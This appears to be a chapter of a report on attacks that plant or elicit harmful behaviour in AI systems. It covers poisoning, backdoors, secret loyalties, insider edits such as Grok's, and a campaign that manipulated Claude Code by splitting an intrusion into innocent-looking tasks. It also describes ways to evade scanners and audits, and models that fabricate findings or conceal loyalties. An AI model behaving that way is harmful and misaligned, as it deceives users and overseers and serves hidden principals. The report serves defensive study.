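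The argument that a model's help adds little when the information is already public is sound for a single fact but weaker when the difficulty lies in putting facts together. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those who used a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that would mean about 54% of the AI group had too. Both groups could reach the public information, so the model helped beyond what that information provided. The study did not test a jailbreak, and a feasible protocol on paper is far from a finished experiment.

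The argument is weakest for agents, because an agent can do the work as well as explain it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a group that the company identified as Chinese state-sponsored. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

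The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were running defensive tests. This exploited competing objectives, since Anthropic wants its model to help defenders. Their software also split each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and each job looked legitimate on its own.

The group gained labour from Claude but little secret knowledge, since most of the tools were standard open-source programs. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours examining a target, writing an exploit and breaking in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the attack. On RAND's scale, a state group's routine operation involves about 100 people, and Anthropic thinks much smaller groups could now attempt attacks of this size.

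The figures come only from Anthropic, which can see its own models' traffic but not what the group did elsewhere. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, including passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims. The group's persistent activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection, and the company banned accounts over the next ten days as it found them. By then the group had broken into several networks and stolen data.

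## How can an attacker plant behaviour before the system is deployed?

An attacker can plant behaviour while somebody is still training the model or assembling the software around it, whereas outsiders who plant text and users who attempt jailbreaks act on a finished system. For example, the kitchen firm's assistant might pay every invoice correctly through months of trials, then pay a stranger when an invoice mentions a certain worktop colour. The invoice would not need to contain any malicious instructions, because the behaviour was already there when the firm bought the assistant.

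### Data, weights and components

An attacker can plant behaviour through data poisoning, which means adding or altering data in pretraining or post-training so that the model learns what the attacker wants. Pretraining is the first stage of training, and most of its text comes from the public web. In post-training, developers fine-tune the model on examples of good replies and then train it towards the replies that people or programs prefer.

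Attacking the weights is more direct. An attacker who has a copy of them can train the model further on chosen examples or edit the weights by hand, then pass the result off as the original.

The system also contains ordinary software, such as plugins, libraries and the code that runs the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with this code from tampering with the model's weights. Malware scanners can look for malicious code, even when an attacker has hidden it in a model file so that it runs when someone loads the model, but poisoned weights contain no such code for them to find.

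| What the attacker changes | Who can reach it | At the kitchen firm |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Anyone who can publish on the web | A stranger posts text that the model's developer later collects |
| Post-training data | The developer's staff and data contractors | A contractor slips in examples of bad payments |
| Weights | The developer, a thief with access to its storage, anyone who republishes a downloadable model | The firm switches to a cheaper model from an unknown uploader |
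| Code, plugins and skills | Their authors, and anyone who takes over an author's account | The firm installs an add-on that reads invoices |

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, argues that investigators should always state where the planted behaviour sits, because the remedies differ. Replacing the model does not remove a malicious skill, and neither replacing the model nor removing the skill clears false memories that an outsider planted at run time. Matsuoka also points out that weights can do nothing by themselves. For example, a poisoned model on a computer with no network connection cannot send anyone the firm's data.

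### A backdoor, defined

An attacker usually prefers to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. If a poisoned model gave bad answers all the time, its owner would stop using it.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a formal definition. Let *V* be a rule that assigns 1 to every input that contains a trigger and 0 to every other input. A model *M* with a backdoor then behaves as follows:

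*M*(*x*) = the attacker's output, if *V*(*x*) = 1
*M*(*x*) = a normal answer, if *V*(*x*) = 0

Real models do not follow the rule perfectly, so the definition allows two error rates. ε₁ is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor fails to fire, and ε₀ is the share of ordinary inputs on which it fires anyway. The attacker needs both to be low. An assistant that paid the stranger on every invoice would have an ε₁ of zero but a high ε₀, and the bookkeeper would catch it within a day.

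The rule *V* can look for something other than a password. Matsuoka's list of possible triggers includes dates, combinations of topics, a particular organisation or country, the name of a connected tool, and facts that build up over several turns of a conversation. Some of these occur only when the model runs inside an agent, so a model that passes tests in a chat window may still misbehave when it has access to a mailbox and a payment tool.

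### Why ordinary testing misses it

If the trigger is a string of ten characters from an alphabet of 64, there are 64¹⁰ possible strings, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. A tester who tried a million every second would need about 36,500 years to try them all. Testing the model on realistic work would not find the trigger either, because the attacker has picked a string that never appears in such work.

This calculation slightly overstates the tester's difficulty. Microsoft found that backdoors in language models are "fuzzy", meaning that parts of a trigger, or corrupted versions of it, often work too, and in some models a single token is enough. If the first four characters of the ten-character string were enough, there would be only about 16.8 million possibilities, and the same tester would finish in 17 seconds.

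But the tester must also recognise the planted behaviour when it appears, which is easy if the model starts writing gibberish and hard if it changes one digit of an account number. The trigger may also be a situation, such as an invoice from a new supplier in the last week of the tax year, rather than a particular string, so the tester can't find it by trying combinations of characters.

### The 250-document study

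Researchers used to measure poisoning as a share of the training data. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that the share hardly matters (Souly, Rando et al., *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training text.

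Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of 50 after the trigger as visible damage.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-weight model but only 0.00016% for a 13-billion-weight one.

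Larger models are easier to poison if the attacker needs a constant number of documents rather than a fixed share of the training data. If he needed a share of 0.1%, he would have to plant about 7,000 documents of this length to poison the smallest model and about 155,000 to poison the largest. With a constant number he needs 250 for either, and the larger model's developer collects text from more of the web, which gives him more places to plant them. A constant number also makes filtering harder, because a filter that removes 70% of an attacker's 1,000 documents still leaves 300, more than the 250 he needs.

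The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained a Llama model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples determined how well the attack worked, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

The pretraining study shows that dilution alone doesn't protect a model, but it doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough to plant a useful backdoor in a commercial one. Gibberish is close to the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant, and of little use to someone who wants a payment redirected. The study measured it at the end of pretraining, so it did not test whether the behaviour would survive the post-training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. A model with 13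 billion weights is also small by current standards.

### From a web comment to the training data

An attacker still has to get their documents into somebody's training data. Earlier work looked at sources such as Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067% of the documents in one recent training corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied the comment sections of ordinary websites. They simulated the attack offline by replacing real comments with poisoned ones in pages from a public web archive, then running the pages through the text extraction and filtering that developers use.

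Their estimate multiplies three chances:

- 3.4% of pages had a comment section;
- 71.9% of planted comments survived the extraction of plain text from the page;
- 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters for length, language and quality.

The product is about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final data would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting software. The same analysis ruled out advertisements, because their content doesn't appear in the text that crawlers collect.

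This figure can't be combined directly with the 250-document result. Graf and colleagues' comments averaged under 40 words, while the poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments contain far less poisoned text. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims. An outsider may therefore find it easier to teach a model that one car maker is better than another than to install a backdoor.

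### Does planted behaviour survive further training?

Evidence from 2024 suggested that planted behaviour often survives later training. According to Microsoft's account, Anthropic's researchers, who had full control of the models, deliberately trained "sleeper agents" that behaved normally until a certain marker appeared, and a range of safety training methods failed to remove the behaviour. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and tested four kinds of attack. Three measurably persisted after the models had been trained into chatbots, and a simple attack that made the model useless persisted when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

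A planted backdoor may not survive later training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers poisoned 2% of the refusal examples in a fine-tuning set, and the model then complied with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Subsequent preference training on clean data disabled the backdoor.

The most worrying result so far concerns agents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which up to 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from an address the attacker controls, so the attacker could change the program at any time without touching the model again.

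Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing the poison. One imitated a conversation in which the agent sees the trigger and runs the command, and the other stated in ordinary prose, such as a changelog or forum answer, that the command belongs with the trigger. They also compared two triggers. The first was a rare string, which the attacker would have to place where the agent reads. The second was any file path containing a particular company's name, which the company's own computers would supply.

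| 4-billion-weight model, 0.1% poison | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| Poison states the rule in prose | 92.7% | 10.5% |
| Poison imitates a conversation | 3.2% | 0.0% |

*Share of test prompts on which the finished agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries.*

The prose version is harder to spot and far more effective. Hu and colleagues suggest that it teaches the model a supposed fact, which later training does not correct, whereas a pattern of conversation is easy to overwrite. The poisoned agents never ran the command on ordinary prompts, and they scored about as well as clean ones on tests of ability. The backdoor showed up only weakly right after pretraining, before the model had learned the format of a conversation, so a check at that stage would probably have missed it.

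The 92.7% figure counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 tries worked. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 8% per try would produce it. That rate would still be alarming for an agent that meets the trigger many times a day. The attack used roughly half a million documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500 and used the rare string, the agent ran the command on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. A constant number of documents was enough to make models produce gibberish, but it has not yet worked well for making agents run commands.

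It is unclear whether larger models will be easier or harder to poison. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the success rate with the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% as the models grew. But when Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another, about 40% of the effect survived fine-tuning in their smallest model and under 15% in one about ten times larger. The two studies used different behaviours, poison and model sizes, so both results may be right.

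### Can an attacker make a backdoor undetectable?

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for some models, whoever does the training can plant a backdoor that is provably undetectable. Its example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications, where the company wants to sell customers a secret way to get approved.

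"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a backdoor that can be added to any classifier, such as one that a company trains to assess loan applications. It uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a check that reads certain minor details of the application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as a signature, and reverses the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. To find an application on which the altered and original classifiers disagree, someone without the key would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. Querying the classifier should therefore not reveal the backdoor, but an expert who reads the code could still see the check.

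The stronger construction applies to a method called random Fourier features, in which training begins by drawing random numbers. The dishonest company follows the method faithfully on the bank's data but draws numbers that contain a hidden pattern. If a certain problem from lattice cryptography is hard, no efficient test can tell the resulting classifier from an honest one, even with access to the weights and training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove something similar for networks with a single hidden layer, under a different assumption. The proofs don't cover large language models, and whether they could be extended to them is an open question.

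The theorem also affects adversarial examples. If an attacker can undetectably backdoor any method that trains classifiers to resist small changes to their inputs, they can produce a classifier that looks as robust as one trained without the backdoor but has an adversarial example next to every input.

Kaneko's paper shows that an attacker who can only poison data does not get this kind of protection. If the rule *V* reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and recover *V*. If *V* is too complex for anyone to learn from examples, training cannot install it, and the attack fails. Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Both the attack and the defender's recovery of the rule succeeded when the rule was simple, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically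 hard.

This result helps defenders less in practice, because they need examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which are hard to find. The kitchen firm would have a few such examples only after it had paid the stranger a few times. The result also doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly, as a dishonest supplier could.

### Looking for backdoors in 2026

Microsoft built a scanner that does not need such examples. It relies on two signs besides fuzziness. The first is that a trigger draws the model's attention (the mechanism that decides which parts of the input count most) away from the rest of the prompt. The second is that a poisoned model tends to reproduce fragments of its poisoning data, including the trigger, when prompted with the markers that normally structure a conversation. The scanner collects these fragments and ranks them as possible triggers. Microsoft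 tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and reports few false alarms. The scanner needs the model's weights, so a customer who rents a model cannot use it, and it works best when the trigger always produces the same output.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's starting point, with less encouraging results. The researchers planted a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter, then had the model write 512 short passages without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, though the researchers' own method, which compares the suspect model with a second model, did make that passage stand out. The trigger was a topic and a tone, so the model had no fixed string to memorise.

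*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that computes a statistic from a suspect model's weights, without running the model, and identifies the word-piece most likely to belong to a trigger. On two small models it found a correct piece in 14 out of 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then simulated an attacker who knows the method, keeps the planted change out of the layers it scans and fills those layers with distracting changes. The method found 0 out of 16, and filling the layers with plain noise did not make the attack less effective. In half of those models the trigger still ranked first at some single place in the weights, so a better way of combining the results from different places might recover it.

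In all three studies, the researchers planted the backdoors they were looking for, so nobody knows how many backdoors from real attackers a scanner would find. If an attacker has read the paper describing the scanner, a clean scan is weak evidence that the system has no backdoor.

### Narrow training with broad effects

An attacker who trains a model to misbehave on one narrow task may also make it misbehave on others. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give violent advice and claim that AI should enslave humans in reply to questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of such questions, 20% of its answers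 were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, for instance for a security lesson. Betley and colleagues infer that the model learns the apparent intent behind the answers as well as their content. Other researchers have found supporting evidence inside the models, including a feature they call a "toxic persona", which training on insecure code strengthens and which then becomes active on unrelated questions.

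Many firms fine-tune models on narrow tasks, so a supplier or contractor could make a model misbehave beyond its task by providing a dataset that looks merely careless. The attacker can also tie the misbehaviour to a trigger, as Betley and colleagues did when they produced models that were misaligned only when a particular word appeared. However, in one follow-up study that they discuss, at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure to cause misalignment, and a small amount of later training on good examples, even from a different field, noticeably reduced it.

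Removing suspicious data does not always help. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers used a model misaligned by training on insecure code to write data made up only of number sequences. They deleted every sequence containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model still became misaligned, although a person checking its training data would have seen only harmless numbers.

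### Cases outside the laboratory

The best-known early case of poisoning is Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, which Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016. Users flooded it with racist and abusive messages, it began to post similar ones, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Not all of its offensive posts came from poisoning, because Tay would also repeat a phrase on request.

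In 2020 somebody poisoned data on VirusTotal, a service for sharing suspicious files that security companies rely on. Researchers at McAfee noticed a surge of samples from one family of ransomware. According to ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, someone had used a program to produce many mutated copies of a single file. Some of the copies could not run, but detectors labelled them as that ransomware anyway, so a detector trained on those labels would learn from bad data.

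Recent cases have mostly involved components rather than data or weights, probably because components take much less effort to tamper with. In July 2025 an intruder inserted instructions into an official release of Amazon's Q coding assistant that told it to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon withdrew the release and said no customer resources had been affected. Two months later the security company Koi reported on an unofficial connector that let AI agents send email through the Postmark service. Its author had published 15 harmless versions, then added a line of code that secretly copied every message to himself. Users who checked one of the harmless versions when they installed it would have found nothing wrong. The rise in malicious skills that ESET reported for the first half of 2026 showed the same approach on a larger scale.

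Poisoned weights have so far appeared mainly in demonstrations. Matsuoka reviewed the public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found separate incidents of destructive instructions, tampered distribution channels and malicious packages that spread by themselves. There was no documented case of the full sequence, in which a hidden rule reaches many agents, lies dormant and then causes damage when a trigger arrives. This may be because attackers have easier methods, but such rules could also be in place already, with triggers that nobody has used yet.

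## What can an insider make an AI system do?

An outsider who wants to plant behaviour in an AI system has to get bad data or code past the people who check it. An insider may be one of those people, or may be able to change the system as part of their job. For example, an insider at the company that trains the model might prepare training data or maintain the safety filters.

### What staff can change

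| What the insider changes | When it takes effect | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The next conversation | Users, if the replies are odd enough |
| Safety filters | As soon as the change goes live | Hardly anyone, if the filter has become laxer |
| Weights | As soon as the servers load the altered copy | Anyone who compares it with the approved copy |
| Reward | Gradually during training, reaching users with the next release | Colleagues who read the scoring code or the model's replies |
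| Training data | At the next release, perhaps months later | Whoever screens the data, if the poison looks suspicious |
| Logs | At once, though the assistant behaves as before | Nobody, unless a second copy exists elsewhere |

In reinforcement learning, a program or another model scores each reply, and training strengthens whatever scores well. This score is called the reward. An insider could add a small bonus to it for replies that recommend one brand of worktop. This would leave only a line of code as evidence, with no suspicious documents in the training data.

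Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider poisoned training data the main danger. Post-training data comes mostly from private sources, so poisoning it usually takes inside access, and they think developers probably check it less carefully than text from the web. They calculate that a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text forces an attacker to plant 1,000 times as much. An insider may be able to read the filter's code, and someone who knows what it misses can avoid most of that extra work.

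They worry less about crude damage to the weights than about a swap, in which the attacker replaces the real model with a poisoned copy. Developers save copies throughout training and record each copy's error, so crude damage would stand out as a sudden jump in error.

A weakened safety filter may go unnoticed because a user whose forbidden request succeeds has little reason to complain. An insider could also plant a backdoor in the filter. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites a 2026 experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to backdoor a constitutional classifier, the type of filter Anthropic uses with its models. The filter lost so little of its general robustness that testers attacking it could have missed the change.

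### Grok, May 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody edited its system prompt. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* quotes xAI's statement that the edit directed Grok to "provide a specific response on a political topic". The topic was "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory.

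Grok began to bring up white genocide in reply to unrelated questions. When a user asked how often HBO had changed its name, Grok answered briefly and then ranted about the topic, according to *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts*. A question about a baseball player's salary had a similar result. The replies were public, so users noticed quickly, and a *New York Times* reporter documented the pattern the same day.

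The replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. On Thursday night it announced that the edit was unauthorised and had broken its internal policies. It restored the old prompt and promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that automated checks miss. But whoever made the edit had got around an existing review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

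xAI's statement gave the time of the edit but did not name the person responsible. Gizmodo suspected Musk, who had been posting about the subject the day before, but had no proof and allowed that employees might have wanted to please him. In February, xAI had blamed a former OpenAI employee for an earlier change that stopped Grok from naming Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation.

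The May edit was noticed because it affected answers to questions that had nothing to do with South Africa. A narrower edit might have lasted for weeks. Prompt edits are also hard to control, because the model may apply them more widely than the writer meant. On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that an instruction to distrust mainstream narratives may have been the cause, but the only evidence for that wording appears to be Grok's own account of its prompt.

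### Later cases at xAI

In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic material and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed an instruction from the prompt, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). xAI blamed a passage in the prompt telling Grok not to fear offending people. Willison found that this passage was missing from the history of prompts xAI had published since May. The company was updating the published copy by hand, so the public could not rely on it to match the prompt in use.

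The same month, users found that the new Grok 4 model looked up Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. xAI said this was unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, this was not an insider attack, although a deliberate change could have produced much the same behaviour.

Some changes came from company leadership. A *Washington Post* investigation, summarised in HuffPost Greece's *Η xAI εκπαίδευσε το Grok του Μασκ με υλικό σεξουαλικής βίας*, found that xAI loosened its filters on sexual content despite internal warnings, while Musk pressed for more usage. Grok later produced large numbers of images that undressed real women. This was a reckless business decision, but xAI had not secretly made its product serve somebody else.

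Colleagues who notice a bad change may also fear losing their jobs if they report it. In June 2026, a former xAI engineer alleged that the company had fired him for raising safety concerns about Grok (Mullick, 2026, *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*).

### Models with a secret loyalty

An insider who can influence training could try to make the model secretly serve a particular person or group. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) lists such secret loyalties among the ways AI could help a small group seize power. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines a secretly loyal model as one that somebody has deliberately caused to advance the interests of a particular actor, called the principal, without disclosing this to operators, auditors, users or others affected.

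Such loyalties vary in how often they are active and how freely the model chooses what to do. The assistant that pays a stranger when an invoice mentions a certain worktop colour has a narrow loyalty in both respects. A model with a broad loyalty would look for chances to help its principal in every conversation and decide for itself what would help most. Researchers have built models with narrow loyalties, but nobody has yet shown that current methods can produce a broad one.

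*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes the first models built with a narrow secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned three open models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, on about 60,000 invented conversations. Some of the conversations taught the models to encourage a user to act, even violently, if the user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit a certain politician. Many of the others taught the models to refuse if the user lacked such views or if a different politician would benefit.

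The loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met the conditions, in at most 2.5% of those where the user's views did not qualify, and in at most 1% of those involving another politician. For a 7-billion-weight model trained without the refusals, the last two rates were 22% and 19%.

Lamerton and Roger then tried to detect the loyalty without looking inside the models. They questioned the models directly, started replies for them to finish, and used three other prompting methods. When the auditor did not know which politician the model favoured, none of these methods exposed the loyalty in any of the seven trained models, even if the auditor knew what activated it. They failed in all 3,150 replies, although the replies came from a fairly small set of handwritten prompts. Telling the auditor the politician's name raised the best result to 17%.

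Reading the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate 100 random conversations from each training mix for suspicious content. When 12.5% of the mix was poisoned, five of the seven conversations rated most suspicious were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three rated most suspicious was. They argue that a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. But an insider might run the monitor themselves, or use subtler data. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked.

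The loyalty also took much more training data than an ordinary backdoor. A fixed trigger phrase worked every time after 896 examples, but the loyalty needed the whole set of 60,000 conversations. That would be a lot of material for one employee to hide from colleagues.

### Would it be worth the trouble?

In October 2025, *Secretly loyal AIs* argued that an attacker would gain nothing valuable from a secret loyalty in Claude 4 Opus, because the model was not capable enough. Banerjee and Aarne likewise thought that current models could not scheme on behalf of a principal but might be able to soon.

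*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay from May 2026, says that catastrophic harm requires three things: the attacker must be able to instil the intended loyalty, the model must be able to hide it, and the model must have the ability and access to act on it. The essay considers the model's ability to hide its loyalty the least certain of these, because developers can read a model's written reasoning and cut off private channels. The most urgent danger is that AI systems will take over AI research, because a loyal model could then pass its loyalty to the models it helps train without further work by the attacker.

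Later training might remove the loyalty, as it might any planted behaviour, unless the model also learned to resist correction. An insider who plants it at the end of training avoids this problem only briefly, because developers keep training their models after release.

The essay argues that secret loyalties should still be easier to defend against than accidental misalignment, which can take almost any form. A secretly loyal model serves a particular principal, and the essay counts only about 25 high-priority candidates, or 500 to 2,000 if every technical insider is included. Different companies' models are also unlikely to serve the same principal, so they can check one another's work. This check would be much less useful if one company pulled far ahead, which the essay describes as more likely than not.

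Even with a short list of principals, the search is large because the tester must also guess what activates the loyalty. If there were 100 plausible conditions and each combination needed 20 test conversations, 25 principals would require 50,000 conversations and 2,000 principals would require 4 million. Even a search that large could miss the loyalty. When Lamerton and Roger ran automated audits knowing both the principal and the condition, the loyalty appeared in only 40–50% of runs on the three main models. One model with no planted loyalty also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of runs, so testers must compare each result with a clean model.

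The essay also predicts that attackers will ask an AI research assistant to do the technical work. Their instructions would then appear in its chat logs, which are easier to monitor than a very capable model. Monitoring the logs would probably catch a junior researcher. It would be less effective against company leaders and states, the essay's main concern, because the essay says that senior executives can bypass monitoring.

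### When the company's leaders give the order

Suppose the chief executive of the company that trains the kitchen firm's model orders his staff to make it quietly steer payments through a bank he partly owns. The staff have permission to change the model, and they follow the usual procedures. Whether this is an insider attack depends on whose intentions for the model's behaviour count.

On one view, the company owns the model, so its leaders decide what the model is meant to do, and the order defines the intended behaviour. This view is simple and suits the many ordinary product decisions that customers dislike. But a chief executive who hides the arrangement from the board for his own profit is acting outside his authority, even by the company's own rules. If the board knows and approves, there is no objection on the ownership view.

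A second answer depends on what the company has told the public. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* recommends that developers put rules against helping to insert secret loyalties in their model specs, the documents that describe how a model should behave. An auditor could then test the model against the spec, and a leader's private order to insert a secret loyalty would violate it. But the company writes its own commitments and can make them vague or change them. For example, Cheddar's *Grok chatbot focus on South African politics was unauthorized* reports that Musk promoted Grok as "maximally truth-seeking", a promise that is hard to test.

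Another test is whether the behaviour harms users. The kitchen firm wants cheap and safe payments, so steering it to the wrong bank works against it, whatever the developer has promised. Used alone, this test would cover far too many behaviours. A refusal to forge a letter also goes against what a user wants, and many products favour their maker's other services.

The definition of a secret loyalty offers a better test because it depends on concealment from the people affected. The developer has the authority to decide what its model does, but not to deceive the firm about it. If the company announced that its model preferred this bank, the owner could write a rule against the preference or buy another model, but hiding it removes that choice. The order is therefore an attack by the chief executive on the firm, though not on the company he controls. It also meets the four conditions of Allahbakhsh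 and colleagues if the tester takes the firm's objective as the one to preserve.

The May 2026 essay defines a secretly loyal model slightly differently, as one that conceals its loyalty from legitimate actors "including the AI developer". This definition fits cases where a rogue engineer is hiding the loyalty, but it fits less well when the developer's own leadership is hiding it.

The same test does not settle the Grok case of May 2025. If an employee acted alone, he attacked both xAI and its users. If Musk ordered the edit, xAI's leadership got what it wanted, but users still received an undisclosed agenda they had not asked for. Concealment is also a matter of degree. Banerjee and Aarne point out that news organisations already enforce editorial policies and that the line between editorial standards and enforced loyalty is blurred.

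### Outsiders who get inside

An outsider can gain an insider's access by stealing a login, recruiting an employee or breaking into software that the staff use. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral reported that it had entered Anthropic's business systems. Its researchers spent several days trying to break in directly, then used AI agents, which found a way in through other companies' business software in under 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

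The agents accessed meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer information, and staff Slack messages, including some about Anthropic's most advanced models. They also exposed contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. Inc. Russia, summarising *The Washington Post*, reports that Anthropic said the agents did not reach customers' conversations, the models' replies, source code or weights. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how serious the intrusion was and whether Cathedral broke the rules of Anthropic's testing programme.

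The intrusion let Cathedral see roughly what an office worker can see, which is a breach of confidentiality. Nothing in either account suggests that the agents could have changed a model, a filter or a prompt. But the information could help with another attack. Salary records might help a spy choose whom to bribe, and internal messages would help him impersonate a colleague. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack that builds on stolen information in this way in a fictional case set in 2028. Spies steal the logins of engineers who train a model and use them to study its data filters. The spies then post poisoned text that will pass the filters, so they never need to alter anything inside the company.

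### Which controls stop which insider?

| Control | An employee acting alone | An intruder with a stolen login | Senior leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval | Stops him if software enforces it | He needs a second login | They may order both people to approve |
| Published prompts | Expose an edit if publication is automatic | Same | Expose an edit, but not a change in training |
| Signed changes | Block a swapped model and identify who signed | Block a swap unless he also steals the key | They may order staff to sign |
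| Independent audit | May find what he planted | Same | May find it, if they do not control the auditor |

Two-person approval would probably have prevented the Grok edit if an employee made it alone and xAI's software had refused to load an unapproved prompt. Approval is a stronger safeguard when the approver is chosen at random. In a team of 200 with two conspirators, a randomly chosen approver for one conspirator's change would be the other conspirator about once in 199 changes, whereas a conspirator who can choose the approver will choose his accomplice every time.

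Publishing a system's prompt lets outsiders check only one of the six things an insider can change. The Decoder reports that in tests from April 2025, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The difference may have come from training or another adjustment that a published prompt would not reveal.

To sign a change, the developer computes a short code, called a hash, from the approved weights and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with access can later recompute the hash from the model in use and check that it matches. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this as a defence against model swaps, but the check can't detect problems already in the approved model. If an insider poisons the training data early enough, the company will sign the poisoned model. Checks during training are also harder, because the weights change constantly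 and there is no fixed version to compare them with.

Banerjee and Aarne also recommend storing logs where nobody can rewrite them, and planting known bad examples to check that the data filters still catch them. They warn that such measures slow researchers down. Dividing knowledge of the filters among teams also leaves only a few people with a view of the whole process, which gives them more power to abuse it.

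Leaders are the hardest insiders to stop because they can often override security controls, justify unusual access and influence internal reviews. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* therefore recommends that controls on training also apply to executives. These controls help only if staff can refuse the chief executive without losing their jobs. An outside auditor is better placed to refuse, provided the company cannot choose which records the auditor sees or dismiss the auditor for what they find. The auditor would also need the weights, training data and logs, because Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that an auditor who can only talk to the model will probably find nothing.

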